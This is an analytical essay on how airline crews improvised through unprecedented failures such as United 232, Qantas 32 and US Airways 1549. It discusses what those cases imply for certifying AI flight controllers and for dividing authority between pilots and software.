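# What Pilots' Improvisation in Unplanned Flight Emergencies Implies for AI Outside Its Training Conditions

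## The decision and the terms it needs

Improvisation in flight means devising and carrying out a new response in real time, with whatever is available, after an aircraft fails in a way nobody planned for. Some airline crews have saved lives by improvising, while others have tried and lost the aircraft. Software already does much of the routine flying, and engineers are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could do more of it. Manufacturers, airlines and regulators therefore have to judge whether an AI controller could cope with a failure nobody prepared it for, and who should be in command if it might not.

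The relevant boundary is the *design envelope*, the conditions and failures for which engineers designed an aircraft and its procedures, and for which regulators approved them. It is wider than the flight envelope, which covers only limits such as speed, load and altitude. An airliner cruising at an ordinary speed and height with no working flight controls is inside its flight envelope but far outside its design envelope.

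Once a flight has left the conditions its pilots or software were trained for, there is little time to argue about who decides. If the software commands a left turn and the captain commands a right one, only one command can reach the control surfaces, and people will have settled which one months or years earlier. *Authority* is the power to decide, and to have one's command carried out when human and machine disagree. Being able to fly the aircraft does not confer it. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong draws that distinction for air taxis in the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026). Yi also notes that a person can be formally responsible for a flight without the time, information or technical means to control how it ends. Yi proposes that regulators and operators sort decisions in advance into those the machine may take,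 those that need a human's confirmation, and emergency decisions that the machine may take alone and people review afterwards. No rule yet backs this proposal, and the last category is hard to define because anyone who lists the permitted emergency decisions must first have some idea of the emergencies.

### Approval against a list of failures

Regulators approve airliners using such a list. Early in a design, the manufacturer's engineers go through each function of the aircraft, work out what would happen if it were lost or malfunctioned, alone or together with others, and grade the result by severity. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets a permitted frequency for each grade. The figures below come from its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

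| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted chance per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (no calculation required) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

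In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. On paper, then, a catastrophe nearly always requires a combination of failures, and its very low probability comes from multiplying theirs. Suppose a backup can fail without anyone noticing, and at any given moment there is one chance in 1,000 that it already has. If the main system fails once in a million flight hours, the chance of losing both is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA uses these figures as an example. The calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. Leaking fluid, a fire, a shared power supply or one mechanic's mistake can disable both systems at once, which makes the real probability far higher than one in a billion, so the FAA has manufacturers search for common causes separately.

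The legal name for the bottom row is "extremely improbable." The binding rule, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), defines this as a failure condition that is not expected to occur even once in the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. The number attached to it came from rough estimates. British officials certifying Concorde in the 1960s put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per 10 million hours for all such catastrophes together. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the target, or one per billion hours.

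The standard applies to one failure condition at a time. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, a single condition exactly at the limit would have a little under one chance in ten of occurring, and a hundred such conditions would produce about nine catastrophes. Designs can be well below the limit. The FAA does not treat the figures as accident-rate goals, and it has kept them because aircraft built this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also concedes that data on component failures are seldom precise enough for accurate estimates, and it will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion where experience indicates that the failure can happen.

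Crew procedures come out of the same analysis. If a manufacturer relies on pilots to keep a failure from getting worse, it must put their actions in the flight manual, and the FAA gives credit for those actions only if they take no exceptional skill or strength. Under the FAA rule for flight controls, the manufacturer must show that the aircraft can fly on and land safely after any combination of failures "not shown to be extremely improbable". A combination whose probability engineers have calculated at less than one in a billion is exempt. Approval therefore doesn't depend on any crew response to it, no one is required to write a procedure, and simulator instructors have none to teach. The best-known case is United Airlines flight 232, which lost all hydraulic power to its flight controls in 1989. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and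 Bhardwaj, 2023) recounts that the manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had all thought such a loss too remote to need a procedure.

Manufacturers may also set aside a single failure if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen. Other failures are never assessed because nobody thought of them. An *unprecedented failure* is a failure, or a combination of failures, for which nobody prepared a procedure, training or an automatic response, whatever the reason.

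Designers must plan for some failures even if they are rare. The FAA requires an airliner to remain controllable down to a landing or a ditching if every engine stops, however unlikely that is. Designers also leave margins for adverse conditions that nobody can define or foresee, and a crew that improvises is often using those margins.

### Layers of flight control and kinds of controller

Flying an airliner involves several jobs that run at different speeds. The fastest is the *inner loop*, which keeps the aircraft stable. Sensors measure how the aircraft is pitching, rolling and yawing, and a computer moves the control surfaces to correct it many times a second. Above that is guidance, which works over seconds and minutes to turn a desired heading, altitude and speed into attitudes and thrust for the inner loop to hold. The slowest job is choosing the goal and destination, including whether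 to carry on or turn back, which runway to use, and whether to land on water instead. This choice depends on the weather, fuel, the state of the cabin and the fire engines at the airport.

In ordinary flight, whoever chooses the destination and plans the path can assume that the lower layers of control work normally. After damage, that assumption is no longer safe. An aircraft that can turn only one way cannot fly the usual approach, and the nearest runway may be out of reach. Whoever chooses the destination therefore needs to know what the inner loop can still do. Authority can also be divided by layer, so software could keep the wings level while the captain picks the runway.

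Four kinds of machine might fill these jobs. Programmed automation, such as a conventional autopilot, follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand. An adaptive controller also runs on written equations, but it changes some of its settings in flight to reduce the gap between the aircraft's actual response and the response a model predicted. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, usually in simulation, where an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the simulated aircraft flies well. A language model is also a neural network, but it is trained mostly on text. It can read a description of a failure or a page of a manual and write a plan, so it suits the slow top layer much better than the fast bottom one.

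A situation is *out of distribution* for a system when it is unlike the data or simulated conditions the system was trained on. Suppose engineers train a controller on simulated flights in which the rudder jams, each time at a random angle up to 20 degrees left or right. A jam at 13.7 degrees may never have come up in training, but the controller will probably handle it because it is the same kind of problem. If the whole tail fin tears off, taking the rudder with it, the aircraft loses the surface that kept its nose pointing into the airflow. Nothing in training behaved like that, so good results on jammed rudders give little reason to expect the controller to respond well.

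"Out of distribution" and "outside the design envelope" mean different things. Flight through ice might be well covered by the crew's procedures but missing from the simulator used to train the controller. Conversely, engineers can simulate a total loss of hydraulics even if the approval analysis excluded it as extremely improbable. This is an advantage for learned controllers, though it only covers failures that somebody has thought to simulate.

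### Skill, rule and knowledge

People have a comparable boundary. The usual description of it comes from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), in which Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, set out three levels of human performance. Skill-based performance is smooth, practised action that needs hardly any conscious attention, like a pilot's small corrections in turbulence. In rule-based performance, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure from memory, instruction or a checklist. Knowledge-based performance begins when no rule fits. The person then has to make the goal explicit, use their understanding of how the system works, and try out plans, in thought or on the system itself, until one works. Most improvisation happens at this level, although the new plan may also require a new manual skill within minutes.

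Moving from the second level to the third is itself hard, because someone used to following rules treats a gauge reading as a cue for a particular action, and to reason about the problem they have to treat it as evidence of what is physically happening. Rasmussen illustrates this with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. One explained that he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedures, which were based on the accidents the designers had anticipated. Another recalled that the operators were "still trying to determine which procedure to go by", but no written procedure covered what was happening. Pilots can lose time in the same search, and so could software that picks responses from a library.

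Machines took over the two lower levels first, for reasons Cummings (2014) gives in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*. Holding a heading, altitude and airspeed means measuring the difference between the wanted state and the actual one and correcting it, and control engineers learn to build such feedback loops. Aircraft sensors measure those quantities very well. Humans, by contrast, struggle to sustain attention for more than 20 to 30 minutes, and their muscles respond about half a second late. Rules were the next easiest to automate, because an if-then procedure translates readily into code. Cummings is more cautious about this level, because the computer has to select the right procedure from its sensor readings, and software that searches for a best solution can weigh only the variables its designers thought to include.

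Neither of these successes can be relied on in an unprecedented failure. Moving a control may do nothing or do something new, so the feedback loop may no longer work as its designers assumed, and the library has no matching entry. Sarter and colleagues concluded in early 2023 that knowledge-based work would stay with pilots for the foreseeable future, because it calls for intuition, judgement and creativity. Machine reasoning has changed too much since then for that forecast to settle the matter.

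Reading the answer directly from the three levels is also a problem, because they describe how a particular performer copes with an event, and the same event can fall at different levels for different performers. A failure that forces a crew to reason from first principles may be routine for an automated controller that has met thousands of versions of it in simulation. It seems fairer to judge both by whether the aircraft gets down and how many people survive.

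### The order of the judgement

Someone who must decide what the AI may do, and what the crew may do, can take the questions in this order:

1. Read the accident record for what crews did when no procedure fitted, including the flights that ended badly.
2. Correct that record for its bias. Successful improvisation becomes famous, and crews who had a similar chance and missed it belong in the comparison.
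3. Identify the abilities that the successful crews relied on.
4. Check controllers against those abilities, starting with the ones engineered for known kinds of damage and going on to learned controllers and then language models.
5. Divide authority outside the design envelope, layer by layer.
6. Arrange the *handover*, meaning the transfer of control between automation and a human, and the means of detecting in flight that a controller has left the conditions in which anyone should trust it.
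7. Test the whole arrangement, crew included, before it carries passengers, and under whatever certification rules then apply to AI.

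## Flying with engine thrust alone: United 232 and similar flights

Pilots cannot move the control surfaces of a large airliner by muscle alone, because the air pushes back too hard. Instead, pumps driven by the engines supply pressurised hydraulic fluid that moves the ailerons (panels on the wings that roll the aircraft), the elevators (panels on the tail that raise or lower the nose) and the rudder. Designers install three or four separate hydraulic systems so that a crew can lose one or two and still have control. A crew that loses all of them has little left to steer with except the engines. At least four crews have flown large jets in that state since 1985. One of them landed without any deaths, while another flight crashed, killing 520 people.

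### Forty-four minutes over Iowa

United Airlines flight 232 left Denver for Chicago on 19 July 1989 with 296 people on board. The aircraft was a DC-10, which has one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. At 15:16, at 37,000 feet, the crew heard a loud bang and felt the airframe shudder. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) that the heavy disk holding the fan blades at the front of the tail engine had burst. A flaw in the titanium, present since manufacture, had started a fatigue crack early in the disk's life. The crack was about half an inch long when United's inspectors missed it, 760 flights before the accident.

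The DC-10's designers had kept the pipes of the three hydraulic systems apart, but all three systems had to reach the tail. Engine fragments cut the pipes of two systems there. The third system's pumps were on the tail engine, and the burst tore parts of that system away. One broken disk had caused three failures that were supposed to be independent. About a minute later, all powered movement of the control surfaces had stopped.

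The first officer, William Records, was flying. He told the captain, Al Haynes, that he could not control the aircraft, which had begun a descending turn to the right. Haynes took over, found that his controls did nothing either, and reduced thrust on the left engine. The wings began to level. Reducing thrust was the first improvised act of the flight, and Haynes did it before the crew had tried to restore hydraulic power.

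The crew then deployed a small generator that drops into the airstream and can power a backup hydraulic pump. They switched the pump on, but there was no fluid left to pump. Their training had covered, at most, the loss of two of the three hydraulic systems, which leaves the third to move the controls. They called United's maintenance centre in San Francisco, but the staff there had no new instructions to give.

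At about 15:29 Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United pilot who trained and examined DC-10 pilots, came forward from first class. Haynes sent him back to look at the wings through the cabin windows, and he reported that the main control surfaces were not moving. Haynes then gave him the throttles, which freed the two pilots in front to work the flight controls. The aircraft kept pulling to the right, so Fitch could not move the two throttles together and used a hand for each.

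Left turns were difficult all the way to Sioux City. The crew dumped fuel and dropped the landing gear using the emergency release. Controllers had planned for a 9,000-foot runway, but the aircraft came out of its last turn pointing at a closed 6,600-foot runway. Haynes continued towards it rather than try to manoeuvre to the longer one, and the ground crews moved their emergency vehicles out of the way.

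The flaps, which let an airliner fly slowly, also depended on hydraulics and stayed retracted. Over the last 20 seconds flight 232 averaged 215 knots (about 400 km/h), far above a DC-10's normal landing speed, and sank at 1,620 feet per minute. Haynes told Fitch to close the throttles. Fitch answered that if he pulled them off "we'll lose it", because engine thrust was turning the aircraft. At about 100 feet the nose and right wing began to drop. The right wingtip hit first, at 16:00, and the aircraft rolled over, broke up and burned.

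The NTSB counted 111 deaths (110 passengers and a flight attendant). Another passenger died of his injuries 31 days after the crash, but investigators listed him as seriously injured because US rules count a death as an accident fatality only if it occurs within 30 days. Including him, 112 of the 296 people aboard died and 184 survived.

### How thrust steers, and why it steers late

More thrust on the right engine swings the nose to the left. For a moment the aircraft keeps travelling in its old direction, so the air meets it slightly from the right. Because the wings are swept back, the right one then produces more lift than the left, and their upward tilt adds to the effect. The aircraft rolls into a left bank, which makes it turn left. Haynes's first move worked the same way. With less thrust on the left, the nose swung left and the aircraft rolled out of its right turn.

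Thrust also changes pitch. The wing engines hang below the aircraft's centre of gravity, so a burst of power pushes the nose up and a cut lets it fall. With the tail surfaces fixed, more power mostly makes the aircraft climb rather than speed up. Each setting of the tail has one speed, called the trim speed, at which lift and weight balance, and an aircraft left alone tends to return to that speed. The pilots of flight 232 had no way to lower the trim speed for landing.

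An aircraft that is too slow gets too little lift, so it sinks and picks up speed. It is descending fast when it reaches the right height, so it overshoots. Now too low and too fast, it gets too much lift and climbs again. This slow rise and fall in height and speed is called the *phugoid*, and the NTSB put its period at about a minute for a large jet. Normally a small elevator movement stops it before the pilot notices.

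A simple calculation gives the size of the problem. Ignore drag, and suppose the aircraft has a trim speed of 215 knots, or 111 metres per second, and a gust has left it swinging 10 knots (5.1 m/s) either side of that. The standard approximation for the period is π√2 × V/g, where V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity:

4.44 × 111 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 50 seconds

The height it gains or loses comes from the exchange of energy, roughly V × ΔV/g, where ΔV is the change in speed:

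111 × 5.1 ÷ 9.8 ≈ 58 metres, or 190 feet

One cycle, starting from the top, then looks like this:

| Time (seconds) | Height against the average path | Speed (knots) | Climb or sink due to the phugoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 feet above | 205 | None |
| 12.5 | On it | 215 | Sinking 1,430 feet per minute |
| 25 | 190 feet below | 225 | None |
| 37.5 | On it | 215 | Climbing 1,430 feet per minute |
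| 50 | 190 feet above | 205 | None |

An aircraft on an ordinary three-degree approach at 215 knots sinks at about 1,140 feet per minute. With the phugoid added, it could hit the ground at nearly 2,600 feet per minute or, 25 seconds earlier or later in the cycle, be climbing slightly as it passed over the runway.

Corrections also take effect late, because a jet engine needs several seconds to speed up from low power, and the aircraft then has to swing its nose or change its speed before its path bends. According to the NTSB, a manoeuvre made with thrust could take as long as 20 to 40 seconds. If the pilot adds power when the aircraft is sinking fastest, 12.5 seconds into the cycle, then with that delay the extra climb arrives between about 32 and 52 seconds. The aircraft is climbing anyway for most of that time, so the correction can make the next swing bigger.

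To damp the phugoid, a pilot has to anticipate the aircraft's motion. Douglas, the manufacturer, advised adding power as the nose is coming down and removing it as soon as the nose rises, in short, hard bursts, because a sustained push starts a new oscillation. The pilot must also use the same two throttles to keep the wings level, since their combined thrust controls pitch and the difference between them controls roll. In simulations of the damaged DC-10, the right throttle had to stay well ahead of the left to keep the wings level. Closing both would have removed that difference and let the aircraft roll, so Fitch had good reason to refuse.

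At 215 knots, an aircraft travels 2.2 to 4.4 kilometres in 20 to 40 seconds. Flight 232 was less than four seconds from the ground when its nose dropped at about 100 feet. Douglas later described an effect consistent with the drop. Within about 100 feet of the surface, the changed airflow can push a DC-10's nose down, and without elevators the pilots can counter this only with a sharp burst of power.

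### The simulator trials

After the accident, the NTSB commissioned trials in a DC-10 simulator programmed to behave like the damaged aircraft, with the simulation checked against flight recorder data. Airline captains, training pilots and production test pilots tried to land it using only thrust from the two wing engines. They could control speed, touchdown point, direction, attitude or rate of descent one at a time, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event".

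It concluded that airlines could not usefully train crews for such a landing, and that the damaged DC-10, though flyable, could not have landed successfully on a runway. It judged that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

The conclusion about training is well supported, at least for training meant to make success likely. These pilots flew a failure that investigators had already analysed, with no risk to their lives, and still could not land the aircraft reliably. But the trials did show which techniques worked best, and Douglas sent these to DC-10 operators in a letter in April 1990. Douglas recommended levelling the wings with the normal controls while any hydraulic pressure lasted, and making small practice turns and descents early. Crews should then fly a long, flat approach and aim towards the far end of the runway, since the aircraft would probably come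 down short of the aiming point. Moving fuel backwards would lower the trim speed, and moving it sideways could level the wings without uneven thrust. Douglas warned that a crew might manage to choose the landing site, or to touch down under control, but would find it extremely difficult to do both.

The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the trials, people moved the throttles by hand, and NASA later got much better results by having a computer control them. The trials do support the narrower conclusion that no human crew could have counted on landing that aircraft.

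The improvisation on flight 232 involved two different jobs. The first was seeing that thrust could replace the controls, which Haynes did very quickly. The second was adjusting two throttles dozens of times to counter a slow oscillation, despite a long delay before the plane responded. The pilots in the simulator failed at this second job. A machine might do it well even if it were hopeless at the first.

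Changing the aircraft was a more reliable remedy than either. The FAA ordered a valve for the DC-10 that closes when one hydraulic system starts losing fluid. This saves enough fluid for the crew to work the inner ailerons and adjust the tailplane, so they can slow down before landing. If the Sioux City damage happened again, the crew would have a prepared response.

### The same loss on three other aircraft

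Japan Airlines flight 123 had also lost all its hydraulics, before flight 232 did. On 12 August 1985 the Boeing 747 was flying from Tokyo to Osaka when its rear pressure bulkhead, the dome that seals the back of the cabin, ruptured. A repair team had patched it wrongly seven years earlier. The escaping air blew off most of the tail fin and broke the pipes of all four hydraulic systems. The three men in the cockpit also tried to control the aircraft with the engines, and they lowered the wheels, whose drag helped to reduce the swings in height. They stayed in the air for 32 minutes. But an aircraft without most of its fin also has a second, faster oscillation, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock, and thrust acts too slowly to stop it easily. The 747 hit a mountain ridge, and 520 of the 524 people on board died. The crew had apparently not put on their oxygen masks,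 and Japanese investigators thought that thin air had probably dulled their judgement.

This crash shows that a failure can be new to the crew facing it even if it has happened before. By 1989 a wide-body jet had already lost every hydraulic system, but DC-10 crews still had no procedure for it. The NTSB cited both this crash and flight 232 as results of inadequate predictions of secondary damage.

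The best outcome came on 22 November 2003, when a missile hit the left wing of a DHL Airbus A300 cargo aircraft soon after it took off from Baghdad. The aircraft lost all three hydraulic systems, and the wing was burning and leaking fuel. The two pilots and the flight engineer spent several minutes learning how the aircraft responded to thrust, lowered the wheels by gravity and flew back to Baghdad. They touched down fast and ran off the side of the runway, but all three survived. The landing shows that a crew can reach a runway on thrust alone, although a full cabin would have made it a harder test of the method.

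The pilots of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 had the most time, but their flight had one of the worst outcomes. On 25 December 2024 the Embraer 190, with 67 people on board, had twice failed to land at Grozny in southern Russia, where it had no GPS signal. The preliminary accident report from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, states that the plane lost its main controls while climbing away from Grozny, after the pilots had decided to return to Baku. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash*, a partial English translation of the same findings, includes flight recorder data showing that pressure in one hydraulic system fell to zero within three seconds of the first impact. The elevators, ailerons and rudder then registered a zero position until the end of the flight.

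The two pilots told air traffic controllers in Grozny that they had lost control after a bird strike. Birds were not the cause, but the pilots were right that they had lost control, which mattered more for flying the aircraft. They considered several airports before crossing the Caspian Sea towards Aktau in Kazakhstan, with the cabin depressurised and its oxygen running out. They lowered the flaps and wheels, and four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the ground about five kilometres from the runway, banked 35 degrees to the right. The crash killed 38 people, including both pilots.

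A year later, Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport published an interim statement, *Промежуточное сообщение о ходе расследования авиационного происшествия с воздушным судном Embraer 190* (2025). The ministry's investigators concluded that fragments of a warhead had presumably caused the damage, but could not establish whose warhead it was. They also found holes, possibly made by steel fragments, in a pipe of the second hydraulic system. The final report was still to come. In April 2026, the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries jointly attributed the crash to an unintentional air-defence strike in Russian airspace.

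| Flight | Damage | Time from damage to ground | In the cockpit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 123, 1985 | Most of the tail fin and all four hydraulic systems lost | 32 minutes | Two pilots and a flight engineer | Hit a mountain; 520 of 524 died |
| United 232, 1989 | Tail engine and all three hydraulic systems lost | 44 minutes | Two pilots, a flight engineer and an off-duty training pilot | Crashed on the runway; 112 of 296 died |
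| DHL A300, 2003 | Left wing on fire; all three hydraulic systems lost | About 25 minutes | Two pilots and a flight engineer | Landed and ran off the runway; all 3 survived |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Hydraulic failure, no working elevators, ailerons or rudder, cabin depressurised | 74 minutes | Two pilots | Crashed short of the runway; 38 of 67 died |

### What the crews worked out and what luck supplied

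All four crews kept a crippled jet in the air for at least 25 minutes, which is hard to attribute to luck. Flight 232 was already in a descending turn when Haynes touched the throttle. The crews of the 747, the DC-10 and the A300 all found that they could steer with thrust, and they learned by trial and error how their particular aircraft responded. Fitch had barely half an hour at the throttles, and at one phugoid a minute, that gave him fewer than 30 cycles to learn the timing.

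Yet the Japanese crew made much the same discovery, and nearly everyone on board died. The location of the damage seems to explain more of the difference in outcomes than anything the pilots thought of. The DC-10 and the A300 each kept a usable fin and two working engines, one on either side. If the burst disk on flight 232 had also disabled a wing engine, Haynes's idea would have helped very little.

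Good weather also helped United 232. Sioux City had 15 miles of visibility, and the crew could see the airport from nine miles out, which mattered because they could not fly a precise instrument approach. Flight 8243 met low cloud and haze at Grozny and had to look for a better place to land. That search took up part of its 74 minutes, so the extra time was not all an advantage.

Fitch's presence on flight 232 was luck, though Haynes had to accept his offer of help and give him the right job. The crew was also lucky that Sioux City's emergency services had practised for a mass-casualty accident in 1987 and held another drill less than five weeks before the crash. But the airport's fire service was equipped for smaller airliners, and NTSB investigators found that a failed water-supply vehicle and cornstalks on the airfield had hampered the firefighting.

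Four flights are too few to show how much an extra pilot or a quicker diagnosis helped, especially as the aircraft, the damage and the weather all differed. At Sioux City, the crew brought the aircraft to the runway but could not choose the point in the phugoid at which it arrived, so the number of deaths could have been very different even with everything else unchanged.

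## Adapting procedures to damage: Qantas 32, US Airways 1549 and others

The crew of United 232 had no procedure for their failure. More often a crew does have one, but it was written for a slightly different failure, and following it exactly would waste time or do harm. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of routine flights, according to a 2013 report cited in Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety*, but that figure includes every fault that a checklist fixes. Improvisation starts when a pilot decides that a checklist step is wrong for this aircraft, and the pilot may be mistaken.

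### Fourteen accidents that could have been worse

Sarter and colleagues looked for such decisions in 14 airline accidents and incidents between 1988 and 2018. They chose flights that ended better than expected, most of them from an FAA database of accident lessons and a pilots' union's airmanship awards. For each flight, they read the official reports, interviews and articles, and watched television documentaries. They then listed what the crew did beyond routine flying and simply following checklists, and sorted these actions into adaptations of an existing rule and actions at Rasmussen's knowledge-based level. Two researchers checked each other's sorting.

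Their lists contain 29 adaptations and 26 knowledge-based actions, but the distinction is hard to apply. One crew's diversion to San Antonio counts as an adaptation and another's to Goose Bay as a knowledge-based action, although both crews were choosing the airport with fewer hazards around it. It seems safer to conclude only that both kinds of action are common on flights like these.

The study cannot show how often adaptation works, because the researchers picked flights that crews had saved and deliberately left the crews' errors out of the analysis. It is still a useful catalogue of what pilots change and why. Qantas flight 32 is the case with the fullest record.

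### Qantas 32: fifty minutes of checklists

On 4 November 2010 a Qantas Airbus A380 carrying 469 people was climbing away from Singapore when a turbine disk in its inner left engine burst. Fragments flew through the left wing and the belly and cut about 650 wires. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the aircraft lost one of its two hydraulic systems, the slats on the front edges of the wings, much of its braking and the ability to dump fuel. Fuel was streaming from the left wing. The other three engines still ran, but none in its normal control mode.

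An A380's computers monitor its systems and display each fault with its procedure, most urgent first. Airbus expects the crew to finish one procedure before starting the next. The captain, Richard Champion de Crespigny, told the safety magazine of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, that 40 checklists queued up in the first second and about 60 more over the next few minutes (*Goal Conflicts and Trade-offs*, 2019). He said a pilot in a simulator session might do four. Sarter and colleagues give different totals, of more than 50 failures and 137 displayed alerts, probably because they were counting different things.

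The pilots considered turning straight back, but they could still control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to circle near the airport and work through the list, which took about 50 minutes. Early on they doubted the computer, because the damage was on the left but the screen showed faults in the hydraulic system powered by the right-hand engines. They called up the engine and hydraulic displays, talked it over, and decided to trust the messages and take them in order. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message had matched a real condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny disagrees, and says he learned months later that most of the hydraulic and brake warnings had been wrong.

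For most of that time, the crew followed the manufacturer's instructions. The ATSB concluded that they had acted "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". But *The dark knights*, an academic paper on resilience in aviation, lists Qantas 32 among the flights whose crews had no training for what they met and had to rely on ingenuity. Both descriptions are partly right, because the crew departed from the computer's instructions only a few times and those departures mattered.

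On Qantas 32, the engine-failure procedure included a fuel transfer, and the crew started it. The second officer then went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw a trail of leaking fuel about half a metre wide. When more fuel procedures appeared, the pilots studied the fuel display for eight minutes and decided not to transfer any more, because they could not tell which tanks and pipes were intact. In 2001, the crew of Air Transat flight 236 had tried to correct a fuel imbalance by sending fuel from the good side towards the leaking one. The fuel leaked out, and both engines stopped.

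Refusing the transfer left one wing heavier than the other, and the difference would grow. But in simulator trials after the accident, pilots could control the A380 at every fuel imbalance they tried, and they rated the effect on its handling as minor.

De Crespigny also set the two outer engines to equal thrust and adjusted speed with the inner right engine alone. An inner engine is closer to the aircraft's centreline, so changing its power swings the nose less. This helped because the aircraft had lost much of its ability to roll.

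By then there were too many failures for him to keep track of, so he stopped trying and listed what still worked, an approach he credits to Gene Kranz, who led a team of NASA flight controllers during the Apollo 13 emergency. His crew still had enough of what they needed: fuel, wings, flight controls, wheels and brakes.

Before the approach, he slowed the aircraft at a safe height and tested the controls, repeating the check as the crew extended the flaps and landing gear. He calls this "the most important decision that I made on the flight". He says neither Airbus nor Qantas had the check in its manuals then, but he knew it from the air force, where pilots use it after a collision or an attack.

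### The landing calculation

The A380 was 41 tonnes over its maximum landing weight and had weak brakes, so the pilots needed to know whether it would stop on Singapore's 4,000-metre runway. They entered the maximum landing weight, the runway, the weather and nine failed systems into a laptop program, which gave no result because the distance it had calculated was longer than the runway. They then entered the aircraft's actual weight, and the program showed that it could stop with 100 metres to spare.

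A heavier aircraft should need more runway. The ATSB traced the odd result to the way the program added its safety margins. At or below the maximum landing weight, it added a margin for every failed system. Above that weight, it added the margin only once. Suppose the margin were 5 per cent:

- added once, it makes the distance 1.05 times as long
- added nine times, it makes the distance 1.05⁹, or about 1.55 times as long

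Airbus later changed the program so that its results would be consistent at all weights.

The other accounts of this episode differ. De Crespigny remembers about a dozen failures and a margin of 130 metres, while Sarter and colleagues write that the crew got an answer by telling the program that the runway was dry. The ATSB's version is the most convincing because its investigators worked out why the software behaved as it did. In each version the pilots gave the program true information rather than adjusting the inputs until it produced the answer they wanted.

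Another pilot advised de Crespigny not to flare, meaning not to raise the nose just before touchdown, because flaring uses up runway. He flared anyway. The aircraft was sinking at about 23 feet per second, and the certified limit for its landing gear was 12. It touched down at under 3 feet per second and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, but the crew had not used full braking throughout the landing. Airbus calculated that full braking would have stopped the aircraft with 1,700 metres left.

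After Qantas 32 landed, fuel ran out of the wing near brakes at 900 °C, and the outer left engine would not shut down. The crew kept the passengers aboard while firefighters laid foam, instead of taking the obvious step of sending everyone down the escape slides. The passengers then left by stairs on the other side, with cabin staff ready to open the slides if a fire started. Nobody was hurt. The ATSB thought this was probably the safest choice. It cited an NTSB study of evacuations in which 8 per cent of the people involved were injured, a rate that would have meant about 37 injuries on this flight.

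The flight had five pilots in the cockpit, with more than 72,000 flying hours between them, because two check captains were on board for an assessment. The ATSB judged that the two regular pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, though perhaps more slowly, but the simulator trials did not test this. Even with five pilots, the crew missed an emergency call from cabin staff trying to report the damage to the wing, because they took the horn for another system warning and silenced it.

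### US Airways 1549: a checklist for a higher altitude

On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after US Airways flight 1549 took off from New York's LaGuardia Airport, the Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese at roughly 2,800 feet and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The crew had about three and a half minutes before the plane came down. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, took the controls, and the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, began the checklist for a double engine failure.

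That checklist did not suit their situation. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (NTSB, 2010) explains that the checklist was designed for a failure above 20,000 feet, which would leave a crew many minutes to try restarting the engines. It was three pages long, and Skiles got through about a third of it before the aircraft reached the water.

About ten seconds after the bird strike, before Skiles had begun the checklist, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. The NTSB found that the crew would never have reached this step if they had followed the checklist in order. The electricity kept the A320's flight computers in normal mode, which prevents the pilot from raising the nose so far that the wings stall. Because Sullenberger had started the unit, the computers kept the aircraft from stalling when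 he pulled his control stick all the way back in the last seconds before touchdown.

Sullenberger first turned back towards LaGuardia. Within about a minute of the bird strike, he told the controller that he might end up in the Hudson River. If he tried for a runway and fell short, the aircraft would come down among buildings, whereas the river was long, open and within reach. All 155 people on board survived. Five had serious injuries, according to the *Airbus SAS A320-214* entry in the FAA's library of accident lessons.

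The NTSB had pilots in a simulator try to glide to LaGuardia or to Teterboro, a smaller airport in New Jersey, instead of ditching. Eight of the 15 usable runs ended on a runway, but in all eight the pilot knew that the failure was coming and turned at once. In one run the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and failed to reach LaGuardia.

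A single delayed run is weak evidence about the effect of a 35-second delay. The immediate turns are more informative, especially for judging a machine, which might not need the 35 seconds. Based on these runs, even a controller that turned instantly would probably miss the runway nearly half the time, and a miss would have put an airliner down in a crowded city. The NTSB concluded that the river offered the best chance of survival. To improve on Sullenberger's choice, a machine would have had to decide faster and predict the glide accurately enough to determine that this attempt would succeed.

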